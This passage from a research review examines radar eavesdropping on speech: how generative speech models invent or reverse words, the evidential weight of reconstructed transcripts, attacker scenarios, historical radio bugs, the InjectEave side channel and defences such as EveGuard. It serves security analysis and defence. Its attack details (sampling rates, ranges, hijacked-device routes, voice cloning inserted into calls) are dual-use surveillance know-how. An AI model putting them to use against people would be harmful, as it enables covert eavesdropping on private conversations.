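In *PASE*, Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much general knowledge of speech helps a network clean up ordinary microphone audio. They started with WavLM, a network already trained on 94,000 hours of speech to predict short hidden stretches from the surrounding sound. They then trained it to remove noise from recordings, and gave the same task to a network of the same design but with no earlier training. On 1,000 noisy test clips, a speech recogniser got 14.35% of the words wrong before any processing. The error rate fell to 7.62% when the pre-trained network cleaned the clips, and rose to 38.62% when the other network did.

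However, the recogniser had correctly identified about 86% of the words in those clips to begin with, so most gaps had clear speech on either side. In mmSpeech's raw radar signal the proportions were roughly reversed, so the words around a gap would often be guesses too, making each guess less reliable.

### How a good guess can reverse the meaning

Suppose someone says "We can't approve the payment". The "t" that separates "can't" from "can" has most of its energy above 3 kHz, where a radar measures little or nothing, and many people barely pronounce it. The vowel may differ slightly too, so the signal favours "can't", but only by 1.5 to 1. From its training, the model has learned that "can" is four times as likely as "can't" in such a sentence. Combining the two gives:

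odds of "can" = 4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.67 to 1

probability of "can" = 2.67 ÷ (2.67 + 1) ≈ 73%

| Basis | "can" | "can't" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal alone | 40% | 60% |
| Expectation alone | 80% | 20% |
| Both together | 73% | 27% |

A model that picks the most probable word will output "We can approve the payment", a fluent sentence that means the opposite of what the speaker said. The measurement was evidence for "can't", but it lowered the probability of "can" only from 80% to 73%. To change the output, the measured signal would have had to be more than four times as likely if the speaker said "can't" than if they said "can".

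The model's choice of "can" is still reasonable. If the 4 to 1 ratio holds for the conversation, "can" is correct about 73% of the time that such a signal occurs. But every mistake changes someone's "can't" to "can". The ratio comes from the model's training data, often audiobooks, and could be badly wrong for a meeting about refusing payments.

### What the radar results show

If the argument is right, it should be easier for a network to make radar speech sound natural than to get the words right. Two results fit this. Listeners rated mmSpeech's output 4.14 out of 5, but an ordinary speech recogniser got 69.9% of the words in it wrong. The RASE winner scored higher than the runner-up on predicted sound quality but lower on ESTOI, an estimate of intelligibility (0.248 against 0.262).

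Neither result is conclusive, since adapting the recogniser halved mmSpeech's error rate and the difference in ESTOI is only 0.014.

Han and colleagues show a network filling a gap. In one of their clips, the radar signal lacked detail even at low frequencies, but the network's output contained that detail and resembled the original recording. They say the network compensated "through learning". This guess was successful, which they could confirm only because they had the original. Such guesses can also be wrong, as when mmWave-Whisper turned "Markham" into "Joseph".

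### Hallucination in speech enhancement

Researchers have studied invented speech much more closely in ordinary audio. None of the following tests used radar, so their percentages don't apply directly to radar, but they used the same families of networks.

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) classes an error as a hallucination if it adds content that is absent from the original or significantly contradicts the original's meaning. Swapping a word for a similar-sounding one is a phonetic error if it does neither. Transcribing "can't" as "can" is therefore a hallucination, even though the two words sound alike, because it reverses the meaning.

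In the *PASE* tests, Rong and colleagues also tried a commercial product, Adobe's Enhance Speech V2. They scored the results with UTMOS, a network that predicts listener ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Adobe's output scored 4.09, higher than the original clean recordings (3.26), but the recogniser made more mistakes on Adobe's output than on the noisy audio.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation*, and Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT-SE*, found the same pattern in UniSE. This system uses a language model, which predicts a recording piece by piece as a chatbot predicts text. The table gives the word error rate in each test:

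| Test | Unprocessed | Natural-sounding system | Researchers' own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues: 1,000 clips with added noise | 14.35% | 21.32% (Adobe) | 7.49% (PASE) |
| Wang and colleagues: 913 clips with stronger noise | 12.0% | 33.6% (UniSE) | 7.13% (L3-SE) |
| Yan and colleagues: 1,000 clips in several languages, with mixed damage | 27.99% | 54.90% (UniSE) | 23.11% (LIFT-SE-U) |

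In the last of these tests, UniSE had the highest DNSMOS, 3.26 against 3.24 for LIFT-SE-U, but nearly twice as many word errors as the untouched audio. LIFT-SE-U scored higher on UTMOS (3.22 against 3.08). Some of the researchers behind the test had also built UniSE, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

The right-hand column supports the redundancy reply, because all three teams built generative systems that reduced the errors. Each team was testing its own design, and the first two made their test and training clips the same way, which probably helped. Still, hallucination is clearly avoidable with a generative network. All three designs try to extract the speech content more reliably before generating any sound. That works when the recording still contains the content, as these recordings mostly did.

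*Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that tested systems on 900 damaged clips in six languages and asked listeners to rate the English ones. A purely generative system got the highest rating, 3.69 out of 5, while the overall winner, which was not generative, got 3.24. In English, a speech recogniser got 68.0% of the characters right after the generative system, 79.2% after the winner and 70.3% with no processing. Listeners preferred the generative system even though its output was transcribed slightly less accurately than the unprocessed audio.

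The generative system did far worse in Japanese, which was not among its training languages. It lowered character accuracy from 74.5% in the unprocessed audio to 36.8%. When the noise was strong, the output sometimes resembled English or another European language, the kind of speech that dominated the training data. This is strong evidence that the model filled gaps in the recovered speech with patterns learned in training.

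### When most of the signal is missing

Recovering speech from radar may be more like generating a voice from silent video, as lip-to-speech systems do, than like cleaning up noisy audio. Lip movements and radar signals both leave many sounds undetermined, though not the same ones.

In *Are These Even Words?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) had ten people transcribe 125 clips from several of these systems, then compared the listeners' word errors with the output of automatic quality predictors. One predictor, DistillMOS, had a correlation of 0.012 with the errors, so its score gave practically no indication of whether people could make out the right words. In a separate test, the researchers generated fluent gibberish, and DistillMOS could not distinguish it from real speech.

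The researchers did better with a different kind of check, in which they transcribed the generated speech automatically and had a language model, GPT-2, score how plausible the text was. The scores correlated with the listeners' errors at 0.593. The correlation was lower (0.496) with a more capable speech recogniser. In a related test, the researchers attribute this to that recogniser's tendency to turn poor audio into coherent text.

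Such a check can catch gibberish, but it would not catch "can" in place of "can't", because "We can approve the payment" is a plausible sentence. In the worked example, it is more plausible than the version with "can't".

### Whisper's transcripts of no speech

Recognisers can also produce words when the audio contains no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes 301,317 runs of Whisper on such audio, of which 121,378 (40.3%) produced text. About two thirds of these outputs came from a set of 1,270 recurring phrases. An investigator might recognise one of those phrases as suspicious, but the remaining third of the outputs appeared only once each and would be harder to spot.

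*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports a similar result for Whisper large-v3, a large version of the model. This version wrote text for 44.25% of 800 clips of everyday sounds, even with its built-in non-speech filter on, and for 76.08% of a larger set of city noises. Two smaller versions of Whisper wrote text for fewer clips in both sets, so a more capable recogniser does not necessarily invent less text.

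The rate is far lower when people are talking. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala cite a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues that found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. Roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. Unsupported content was more common in recordings with long pauses or weak voices, and voices in radar audio are almost always weak. The hallucination rate for radar audio could fall anywhere between these extremes, and adapting the model to radar recordings could raise or lower it.

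Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also tested a remedy. They identified patterns of activity inside Whisper that accompany invented text and suppressed them whenever the model's estimate suggested that a clip might contain no speech. Averaged over three versions of Whisper and three sets of sounds, the hallucination rate fell from 31.31% to 3.74%. However, Whisper also wrongly rejected between 0.4% and 10% of real speech clips, all audiobook readings, depending on the version and the test set. Faint radar speech looks much more like noise, so the remedy would probably discard more of it.

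### What a reconstruction is worth as evidence

Errors in reconstructed speech can harm the speaker. If the network turns a refusal into "We can approve the payment", an employer or a police force that reads the transcript may ask the speaker to explain an approval they refused to give. The speaker would struggle to prove the error, because the eavesdropper usually has no ordinary recording to compare with the reconstruction. Someone who did approve the payment can also claim that the network invented the words. This uncertainty gives the target little protection, because an eavesdropper can act on a transcript even if it is wrong.

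Evidence that someone said a word should be more likely to appear if they said it than if they didn't. In the worked example, when the signal is that ambiguous, the model outputs "can" whichever word the speaker used, so its output is not evidence that they said "can". The only evidence is the signal itself, which slightly favours "can't". Whether a court would admit such a recording is a separate legal question.

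Investigators could also count the same expectation twice. Someone who already suspects that the speaker approved the payment could take the word "can" in the transcript as confirmation. But that word came largely from a similar expectation, built into the model, about what people say, so it isn't independent evidence. It is safer to use a transcript only as a lead and check it against something else, such as a bank record.

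A reconstructed voice is also weak evidence of who was speaking. Rong and colleagues call changes to the speaker's voice "acoustic hallucinations" and measure them with a network that scores how alike two voices are, where 1 means identical. Noisy recordings scored 0.77 against the clean originals. Adobe's enhancement lowered the score to 0.60, and LLaSE-G1, another generative system, lowered it to 0.42. Their own system scored 0.80, but only when they supplied it with fine acoustic detail from the recording. Without that detail it scored 0.57 while the word error rate hardly changed, so a system can recover the words correctly and still alter the speaker's voice.

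Radar supplies very little of that fine detail. It can measure the pitch of a voice, which might help rule a speaker out, but many people have similar pitches. VibSpeech creates a more serious problem because it fills in the missing frequencies from a sample of the target's voice. If an eavesdropper supplies a recording of the person they suspect, the output will tend to sound like that person, even if someone else was talking.

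Natural sound may also make people trust a recording too much. A listener who hears a burst of noise over a word knows that the word is uncertain, and a generative network removes that warning. The contest ratings show that people can prefer a less accurate version, but Saijo and colleagues asked listeners only about overall quality and didn't let them hear the original. It is reasonable to worry that listeners would also believe the words more, but these ratings don't measure that.

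### What an honest report would include

A report on reconstructed speech should give a confidence for each word and list the likely alternatives. For the example above, it would show "can" at 73% and "can't" at 27%. Ideally, it would also separate the measured and guessed contributions to those figures, so that a reader could see that the signal alone favoured "can't".

These percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 73% of the words marked 73% are correct. Checking this requires known speech recorded under similar conditions. A recording of the same room with nobody talking would be a valuable control, since any words in its transcript must be false.

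The reconstruction should come with the unprocessed signal and a note of which frequencies the network predicted. A reader could then check whether the radar measured any vibration at the moment of a disputed word. This comparison is limited because raw radar audio is rarely intelligible, but it can show where the network produced a clear phrase from pure noise.

The report should also disclose any topic, name or voice sample that the operator gave the system, since each can steer the output towards what the operator expected. If a generator uses random numbers, the operator should run it several times and report any words that change. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every run uses the same trained model and can repeat the same mistake.

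Doubtful passages should stay in the report with a clear label. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala similarly recommend keeping Whisper's uncertain segments and flagging them for another transcription or human review. For radar speech, the reviewer should write down what they hear before seeing the machine's transcript, because it is difficult to hear "can't" in a noisy recording after reading "can".

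## Who could use it, against whom, and has anyone done so?

There appears to be no public record of anyone outside research using radar to recover speech from an ordinary vibrating object. The closest known spying tools paired a radio beam with a bug planted in the room. The hypothetical attacker in published papers either brings a radar to the target or takes over one that is already there.

### The attacker who brings a radar

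For mmSpeech, Han and colleagues imagine an attacker who has a portable radar, inside or outside the room, and has never heard the victim speak. The hardest requirement to meet is that a vibrating material must already be near the loudspeaker. Anyone who had to enter the room to place it could leave a microphone instead.

Chang and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker might still prefer radar: victims can find hidden microphones with detectors, and a microphone outside a soundproof room picks up nothing. Their study assumes an attacker with far more help than the one in Han and colleagues' scenario. The attacker knows the layout of the room, has recordings of the victim's voice from public sources, and may visit the room before the attack to play those recordings through a loudspeaker and measure the vibrations. Those measurements would give a neural network training examples from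 the target room, surface and voice.

Chang and colleagues were testing a defence, so they assumed the worst case. Few real attackers would have all the advantages they assumed. Recordings of a politician or chief executive are easy to find, but a private visit to their meeting room is much harder to arrange. Without that visit, the network would have to process signals from a room and surface that were not in its training data.

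The radar also has to point at the right object. *SuperEar* (2025), which presents a rival attack that picks up the sound of a phone's earpiece instead of its vibration, reports that three earlier radar systems need aiming, and that one of them, mmEve, needs continuous alignment with the phone. It also calls the radars costly, though the Penn State researchers describe theirs as off-the-shelf. Researchers promoting a rival method have an incentive to stress such drawbacks, but the point about aiming is sound, since mmSpy could not handle a caller who walked about.

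This kind of eavesdropping suits surveillance of a chosen person better than mass surveillance, because the attacker has to get within a few metres of the victim and stay there while the conversation lasts. An intelligence agency or a corporate spy might do that for an important negotiation. A neighbour or former partner could also get close enough, but would have to reproduce a research prototype and would probably find spyware easier.

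### The attacker who takes over a radar

Chang and colleagues also consider an attacker who plants malware in a radar-equipped device near the victim. This attacker does not need to visit the building, and nobody would be surprised to find the device there.

An attacker would have difficulty getting the raw radar data. A motion sensor may report only that somebody is in the room, after its software has discarded the underlying measurements. The radar would also have to take at least 8,000 phase readings a second to capture speech frequencies up to 4 kHz, while a few readings a second are enough to follow someone's breathing. Malware might therefore have to change how the radar operates as well as copy its data, and some hardware may not allow that. The device would also have to face a surface that vibrates with the speech.

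In a similar attack using light, Chang and colleagues' LidarPhone picked up sound vibrations from about 1.5 metres away with the laser range sensor of a robot vacuum cleaner. This makes an attack through a hijacked household radar more plausible but does not demonstrate one. In the mmSpeech and Penn State tests, the researchers had full control of the radar.

Many devices with a radar, such as phones and smart speakers, also have a microphone. An attacker who controlled the whole device would usually get better sound from the microphone, so a hijacked radar matters most when the device has no microphone or the owner has switched the microphone off.

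The technique could also matter if a device restricts access to its microphone more tightly than access to its radar. Phone motion sensors offer a precedent. In Texas A&M's *Research hack reveals call security risk in smartphones* (2023), Ahmed Tanvir Mahdad explains that a standard attack on a phone taps the microphone. His team instead used motion sensor data to detect information about the caller. Chang and colleagues call such sensors "zero-permission" because an app can read them without asking the user.

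### What the public record shows

Spies used radio beams to eavesdrop on speech long before neural networks. In the best-known case, Soviet agents hid a bug inside a carved Great Seal of the United States and gave the carving to the American ambassador in Moscow. The bug had no battery. When the Soviets aimed a radio signal at it from outside, a thin diaphragm that moved with the speech in the room altered the signal that came back. Today's experiments rely on similar physics, but the Soviet diaphragm was built for the purpose and hidden in advance.

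The US National Security Agency (NSA) later developed a bug called LOUDAUTO, which Crypto Museum's *LOUDAUTO* dates to around 2007. Once planted, the bug picks up speech with a microphone and transmits it by changing how it reflects a radio beam from a nearby listening post. The security expert Bruce Schneier's *LOUDAUTO* quotes the bug's entry in a leaked NSA catalogue, which gives a range of over 20 feet (6 metres) from the talker to the bug for speech at normal office volume.

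The same catalogue lists a portable radar called CTX4000 as operational. Its main uses, according to Schneier's *CTX4000* (2014), were collecting data from computer screens and printers. Neither use required the radar to measure vibration.

The US Army Research Laboratory has studied how sound changes an object's radar reflection, to help identify concealed threats. Its researchers play a known sound at an object and measure the radar response, whereas an eavesdropper uses the reflection from a known object to recover an unknown sound.

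Some papers make malicious use sound more established than it is. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a 2025 survey by Han, Yang and colleagues (a different team from mmSpeech's), describes attackers who hide radio sensors behind walls to learn a household's habits, and a thief who identifies an empty house from its Wi-Fi signals. The survey calls these real-world examples, but presents both as things an attacker could do rather than things someone did.

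The lack of public cases is only weak evidence against secret use. The NSA catalogue described equipment from around 2007 and 2008, but the public did not see it until *Der Spiegel* published it at the end of 2013. An attacker who measures an everyday object from outside also leaves no bug or malware for the victim to find.

The lack of reported cases is slightly better evidence that criminals aren't using the technique, because arrests and the sale of hacking tools often expose their methods. They may also have little reason to use radar, since other ways of listening are easier.

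### Easier ways to listen

A hidden microphone or phone spyware usually gives much better sound than radar, and the attacker can be anywhere once it is in place. Radar is most useful against a target who keeps microphones out of the room and whose devices are hard to hack.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Reported range | Sound recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden microphone | Entry to the room, or control of a device in it | Any distance, if it can send out the sound | Clear speech from people in the room |
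| Phone spyware | Control of the phone | Any distance, over the internet | Clear speech near the phone |
| Light-based listening | A clear view of a vibrating object | About 35 m for one system | Weak at high frequencies |
| Passive electromagnetic leakage | A vulnerable device nearby | 0.5–1.5 m for two systems | Audio from the device's circuits |
| InjectEave | A vulnerable device of a known model | 1–6 m; 30 m with an amplifier | About 22% of words wrong in one test |
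| Radar | A suitable surface, in view or behind a light barrier | About 5 m | 34.2% of words wrong for mmSpeech |

The two error rates come from different tests, so they don't show that InjectEave is the more accurate method.

Optical eavesdropping works from further away than radar. Chang and colleagues list a range of at least 35 metres for Lamphone, which recovers sound from the vibration of a light bulb. But a curtain blocks light, and lasers or bulky cameras can give the attacker away. Chang and colleagues cite a review that judged optical attacks impractical for these reasons. Radar, by contrast, passes through curtains and thin partitions.

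Electronics can leak speech too, because changing currents in a circuit give off radio waves. Onishi, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the digital microphones in modern devices unintentionally transmit the sound they pick up. The University of Florida's *Eavesdropping on laptop, smart speaker microphones demonstrated in new security attack* describes the recovered speech as full of static but easy to understand, even through walls. This leak is particularly serious because it carries the voices of people in the room, which the vibration experiments have struggled to recover.

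### InjectEave and the 30-metre figure

InjectEave also takes sound from a device's electronics, but it causes the leak by sending in a radio signal. In *Injected and Leaked*, Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) sent this signal into headphones and other devices, where it mixed with the audio in the circuits and carried some of that audio back out. The method doesn't rely on vibration, so movement in the room affects it much less than it affects radar. Heavy walls also affect it less. In one test, a concrete barrier lowered the success rate for headphones by only 3%.

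Yan and colleagues' headline result is eavesdropping on headphones from up to 30 metres, but they reached that distance only with a power amplifier and only with two models of wireless headphones. They support the figure with sample recordings and give no word error rate at 30 metres.

With the study's standard equipment, the maximum range for audio devices was between 1 and 6 metres. These figures are generous because the range was defined as the distance at which the receiver still detected a steady tone in five out of 30 trials, which is much easier than following a conversation. The project page includes a demonstration with headphones at 6 metres, but in a separate test the success rate for one of the two best headphone models had fallen to 4.4% at 5 metres.

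At a closer range of 50 centimetres, a diffusion model raised STOI, an estimate of intelligibility, from 0.58 to 0.72. With the headphones playing at 65 dB, a typical level for a private business call, Whisper got about 22% of the words wrong. But the conversations were computer-generated, and the attacker needs to know the model of the target device and test a similar one beforehand.

InjectEave also works much better on what a device plays than on what its microphone picks up. A headphone driver runs on 1 to 2 volts, while a microphone produces a few thousandths of a volt, so the microphone's leak is far weaker. The maximum range was about 30 centimetres for two separate microphones that Yan and colleagues tested. At longer distances, an eavesdropper would hear the remote caller but probably not the person wearing the headphones, much as with a radar aimed at an earpiece.

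The InjectEave project page, *A New Class of Injection-Induced EM Side Channels*, warns that the attack may threaten headphones and smart-home devices from "up to tens of meters away". The longest distance for the smart fans and lamps in the study was about 10 metres, which required a more sensitive receiver. The claim of tens of metres is based on the amplified headphone test.

In an office test, Yan and colleagues went beyond eavesdropping. They listened to a landline call through a wall, cloned the remote caller's voice and inserted false replies into the call. In one example, the real caller said "Yes, I agree" and the cloned voice added "Actually, I disagree". The attacker stood only half a metre from the phone.

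### What could change the risk

Commsrisk's *The Radar That Hears Your Phone Calls* reports that millimetre-wave radars are already in modern cars, virtual reality headsets and industrial robots. As they become cheaper and more common, attackers will find it easier to buy one and will have more devices to hijack. Most of these radars will never be both close to a private conversation and pointed at a suitable surface, so far fewer could be used for eavesdropping than are sold.

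Wi-Fi sensing is also in use, but for coarser tasks. Some internet providers offer motion detection through home routers, and the 2025 survey describes research systems that track breathing and gestures. Wi-Fi's longer waves are far less sensitive to tiny vibrations, and Wei and colleagues needed specialised radio equipment to recover loudspeaker sound from Wi-Fi signals. For now, a home router is much more likely to reveal whether someone is home than what they are saying.

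Sensing by mobile networks is more of a plan than a product. The survey includes 5G-Advanced and 6G, the next stages of mobile technology, among the emerging systems that could bring new security risks. It warns of misuse at the level of whole networks, which would remove the need to get a radar near each victim. Distance is a serious obstacle to doing this with speech. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of its distance from the radar:

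loss between 3 and 100 metres = (100 ÷ 3)⁴ ≈ 1.2 million times

A base station has more power and larger antennas than a portable radar, but it would have to make up most of that loss and often work through solid walls. Since WirelessTap barely worked at three metres, published research gives no reason to think that a mobile network could pick up a phone call from the street.

Better speech models could raise the risk without any new radar. mmWave-Whisper used a version of Whisper from 2022, and speech and language models have improved a lot since then. A newer model could recover more speech from the same weak signal, although it couldn't recover words that left no trace in it. AI coding agents also reduce the skill needed to rebuild a published system. Basak and colleagues expect the attack to become more effective as radar technology advances, and better models could do even more with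 a better signal.

### Useful work with the same technology

Most radio sensing is unrelated to spying. The survey describes systems that monitor breathing and heartbeat in elder care, detect intruders, and switch off equipment in empty rooms. They can do this without filming anyone, an advantage in a bedroom or bathroom.

Radar can also help with speech when the talker wants to be heard. WaveEar was meant for voice assistants in noisy places, and RadarVox for robots in homes where several people and machines may talk at once. A program can separate overlapping voices from a single microphone recording, but the separated voices come out in no particular order. A robot that picks up "turn off the oven" and "leave it on" therefore can't match each command to the person who said it. Radar can measure the throat movements of people at different distances and match each person's movements to one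 of the voices.

Xu and colleagues matched voices to speakers with over 80% accuracy in this way. They also report an improvement of more than 13 dB over microphone-only methods on a measure that compares each separated voice with the recording of its supposed speaker. Much of that gain probably comes from assigning voices to the right people, because even a perfectly clear voice scores badly if the program assigns it to the wrong person. They made most of their test mixtures by combining separate recordings, so people talking over each other in a real room could be harder to separate.

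These researchers prefer to use radar alongside a microphone, which is encouraging for privacy because a robot that already has a microphone has little need to reconstruct speech from radar alone. But their research also produces paired radar and voice recordings that an eavesdropper could use to train a neural network, and Xu and colleagues have made theirs public.

### Why researchers publish attacks

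The Penn State researchers present their work as a warning. In IET's *Sensors able to detect phone vibrations to eavesdrop remotely*, Suryoday Basak says that as the technology becomes more reliable, its misuse "becomes probable". Publication gives manufacturers a chance to respond before that happens and lets other researchers test defences against realistic attacks. Chang and colleagues, for example, rebuilt several published attacks to see whether their software could stop them.

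Attackers can also read the published research. *Building Retro Reflectors*, by Schneier, reports that after the NSA catalogue leaked, the researcher Michael Ossmann rebuilt some of its radio bugs and found that they could be remarkably simple. Ossmann worked openly, but a less scrupulous engineer could have done the same. When a reader objected to republishing the catalogue, Schneier called the argument valid but feared that "the bad guys know it all" while defenders had not studied the details.

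Schneier's reply is more convincing for intelligence agencies than for criminals. An agency with its own radar engineers probably learns little from a university paper, but a criminal or private investigator might save years of work. What researchers publish therefore matters as much as whether they publish. A manufacturer that knows a phone's vibrations leak speech at half a metre can usually act on it without a working attack program.

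Before publishing InjectEave, Yan and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturers, but they had received no reply by the time of publication. They released their recordings and speech-enhancement code, but left the working frequencies out of their table of results and held back the software that controls the attack, offering both only to trusted researchers. Withholding these details slows down a casual imitator, but a skilled one who knows that the attack works could still search for them.

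## Which technical defences have been proposed, and do they work?

Radar eavesdropping needs a sound, a surface that the sound shakes, a radio path to that surface, and a radar that records the movement in detail. A defence can interfere with any of these, but most proposals are only a few sentences at the end of a paper about an attack. In their 2025 survey of radio sensing, Han and colleagues (not the mmSpeech team) name only two defences against speech eavesdropping, the EveGuard software and a programmable surface for phones. These two have the most detailed published tests.

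| Where it acts | Defence | Evidence against speech eavesdropping |
|---|---|---|
| Sound source | EveGuard | Detailed tests, including attackers who knew of it |
| Sound source | Masking noise | Quiet noise tested, with little effect |
| Sound source | Lower volume | Measured in tests of attacks |
| Vibrating surface | Damping and loudspeaker placement | Suggested, with some indirect evidence |
| Radio path | Programmable surface on a phone | Tested at half a metre |
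| Radio path | Reflecting surfaces in a room | Tested on movement, not speech |
| Radio path | Metal shielding | Limited testing |
| Radio path | Jamming | Suggested |
| Radar device | Limits on data, added noise, radar detection | Suggested |

### Altering speech before playback

EveGuard, designed by Chang and colleagues, changes speech slightly before a loudspeaker plays it. It relies on radar picking up mainly low frequencies and on people being much less sensitive to sound below 500 Hz than to sound between 1.6 and 4 kHz. A low-frequency sound can therefore dominate the radar recording and still be hard for a listener to notice.

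The researchers first asked 24 listeners to write down noisy sentences, to check how much low-frequency noise people tolerate. Noise below 500 Hz did not affect their understanding as long as the speech was more than 6 dB stronger than the noise. When the noise extended up to 1 kHz, the speech had to be more than 16 dB stronger.

EveGuard filters the speech, which subtly alters the balance of its frequencies, and adds a faint signal below 500 Hz. The added signal is 16 dB weaker than the speech, or about a fortieth of its power, but the vibrating surface responds more strongly to low frequencies. If the surface's movement falls with the square of frequency, as in the model described earlier, a 250 Hz tone would move it 16 times as far as a 1 kHz tone at equal sound pressure. Even if the 250 Hz tone were 16 dB weaker, it would move the surface about two and a half times as far.

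A neural network determines the changes. To train it, Chang and colleagues needed to predict what a radar would record, so they made radar recordings in 72 arrangements of object, distance, angle and volume. They used these to train a second network to turn ordinary audio into simulated radar audio, and its spectrograms were about 94% similar to real ones. During training, the first network altered speech, the second converted the result into simulated radar audio, and the researchers ran several speech recognisers on the output. Training rewarded changes that caused recognition errors and penalised changes that moved the sound too far from the original.

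### How well EveGuard worked

Chang and colleagues tested EveGuard in a different room from the one used for training, and with different speech and different recognisers. They gave the attacker the advantages described earlier, including training recordings from the target room. The loudspeaker played speech near a sheet of tinfoil, and the radar measured the foil:

| Sound played | Word error rate | Digits identified | Distortion | Sound quality for listeners (PESQ) |
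|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected speech | 8.5% | 98% | 3.3 | – |
| Speech with random noise | 12.8% | 94% | 7.7 | 2.54 |
| Speech altered to fool ordinary recognisers | 15.5% | 78% | 7.4 | 2.63 |
| Speech altered by EveGuard | 68.2% | 3% | 13.4 | 3.42 |

With no defence, this attacker got fewer than one word in ten wrong, compared with mmSpeech's 34.2%. EveGuard raised the error rate eightfold. The other two methods raised it much less, even though Chang and colleagues allowed them the same amount of added sound. Those two methods also lowered the sound quality below 3, the level the researchers consider necessary for a good call.

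The paper's headline figure of over 97% protection means that the attacker's classifier got at least 97% of the digits wrong in the digit test. Random guessing would get 90% wrong, so 90% is the fairer baseline. The classifier's below-chance accuracy suggests that the altered sound misled it rather than merely hiding the digits.

The word error rate of 68.2% is less conclusive, because up to about a third of the words could still be right, and some of them might be important. mmSpeech had a similar error rate until its developers adapted the recogniser, so a high rate doesn't prove that the words are missing from the signal.

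Human listeners did worse than the recogniser. In an online study with 24 volunteers aged 20 to 40, 94.8% of the responses to the eavesdropper's audio reported no discernible information, and the rest reported a few vague words. The paper describes these as percentages of participants, but 94.8% of 24 isn't a whole number of people. The volunteers also rated the naturalness of the protected speech as it would sound in the room, giving it 4.59 out of 5, compared with 4.69 for the original. The study can't show how the added low frequencies would sound on a large conference loudspeaker, which may reproduce them more strongly than the volunteers' own equipment did.

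Both changes were necessary. The attacker identified 17% of the digits with the filter alone, 55% with the low-frequency signal alone, and 3% with both. The protection also held when the researchers changed the distance, angle, volume, vibrating object and type of radar. At 85 dB, for example, the word error rate was still 66.8%. EveGuard also worked against other vibration sensors, raising the word error rate from 12.2% to 73.2% for a light-based attack and from 15.4% to 88.6% for one using a phone's motion sensor.

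### Attackers who know about the defence

Chang and colleagues also tested EveGuard against attackers who knew how it worked. The protection weakened slightly but remained effective. In the attackers' best results, the word error rate fell from 68.2% to 61.5%, and the share of digits identified rose from 3% to 9%, which is about what guessing would achieve.

These attackers did not have the exact network that altered the speech. Assuming this is reasonable for a prototype but less so for a commercial product, because an attacker could buy a copy and study it. EveGuard varies its changes at random, which should make them harder to learn, but only independent tests could show how well it would resist skilled attackers who had years to study it.

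### What EveGuard costs and what it leaves exposed

EveGuard needs no special hardware near the loudspeaker, but it does need computing power. It processes speech in 50-millisecond pieces, each of which took between 2.7 and 11.7 milliseconds. Even including the time needed to collect a piece, the total delay is well within the 150 milliseconds that Chang and colleagues give as the limit for a good internet call. However, they measured these times on computers with graphics cards, and many loudspeakers and phones have much less computing power. They suggest moving some of the work to a cloud server, but this would send private speech to another computer.

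EveGuard's larger limitation is that it only works on sound from a loudspeaker. It can't alter the voice of someone in the room, so in an online meeting it would protect the remote participants but not the people at the table. More recent results cast some doubt on a 2021 review, cited by Chang and colleagues, that judged eavesdropping on live speech unlikely in practice. Shi and colleagues measured foil 20 centimetres from live talkers and identified 87.2% of spoken digits with labelled recordings of the victim, and 49.8% without them. Wang and colleagues also used live voices in their attack on in-person meetings. They told the speakers apart and strengthened the speech signal, but did not report how many of the live speakers' words they could recognise.

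Chang and colleagues suggest that a future system could detect live speech and play a protective sound in response. It would have to react almost immediately and couldn't remove anything from the talker's own voice.

### Masking noise and lower volume

The mmSpeech researchers, Han and colleagues, propose masking speech with noise between 0 and 4 kHz that is too quiet for people to notice. This is difficult because that range includes the frequencies people hear best. In the EveGuard test, random noise noticeably reduced the quality of the speech, but the attacker still identified 94% of the digits.

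Louder noise would hide more of the speech. It could also protect people speaking in the room, because it shakes the same surfaces as their voices. But they might raise their voices to be heard over it, which would undo some of the benefit. Steady noise is also the easiest kind for a program to estimate and subtract.

Turning the volume down is simpler. A reduction of 10 dB cuts the surface's movement to about a third, and mmSpeech's output became much more distorted as the volume fell from 65 to 55 dB. Lowering the volume has no drawback if everyone can still hear. However, Han and colleagues tested only one system, so their results don't establish 55 dB as a safe level.

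Headphones reduce the sound in the room much further, although they vibrate too. The survey by Han and colleagues lists a radar attack on headphones with a maximum range of 2 metres, compared with 5 metres for attacks that use everyday objects. Headphones can also leak sound electronically, as the InjectEave study showed.

### Damping and loudspeaker placement

The mmSpeech team also suggests, but did not test, attaching damping film or acoustic insulation to walls, windows and nearby objects. Based on the formula for a vibrating surface, doubling the damping should halve the movement at the surface's natural frequency but make little difference well above it, where doubling the mass would halve the movement. A thin film that adds damping but little weight would therefore protect only part of the speech range.

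Measurements by Shi and colleagues support the idea that heavy, complicated objects leak less speech. Without labelled recordings of the victim, their system identified 76.1% of digits from a paper bag and 45.9% from a printer. At 5 metres, the paper bag still worked well, but the printer produced no recognisable speech pattern. Removing a paper bag is easier than damping it, but a room usually contains many light objects, and an eavesdropper needs only one that vibrates enough.

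Han and colleagues recommend keeping loudspeakers away from surfaces that vibrate easily or reflect radar well. Shi and colleagues found that the signal from foil weakened as they moved the loudspeaker away. With speech at 65 dB, it stayed above their threshold only within about 60 centimetres. A different radar or processing method could work with the loudspeaker farther from the foil, so 60 centimetres isn't necessarily a safe distance. Moving nearby objects also doesn't stop a radar from measuring the loudspeaker's own diaphragm directly.

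Basak and colleagues suggest shielding a phone's earpiece so that less of its vibration reaches the outside, but they did not build or test a shielded phone. Since the vibration spreads through the phone's whole body, covering the earpiece alone would probably not be enough.

### A phone surface that changes the echo

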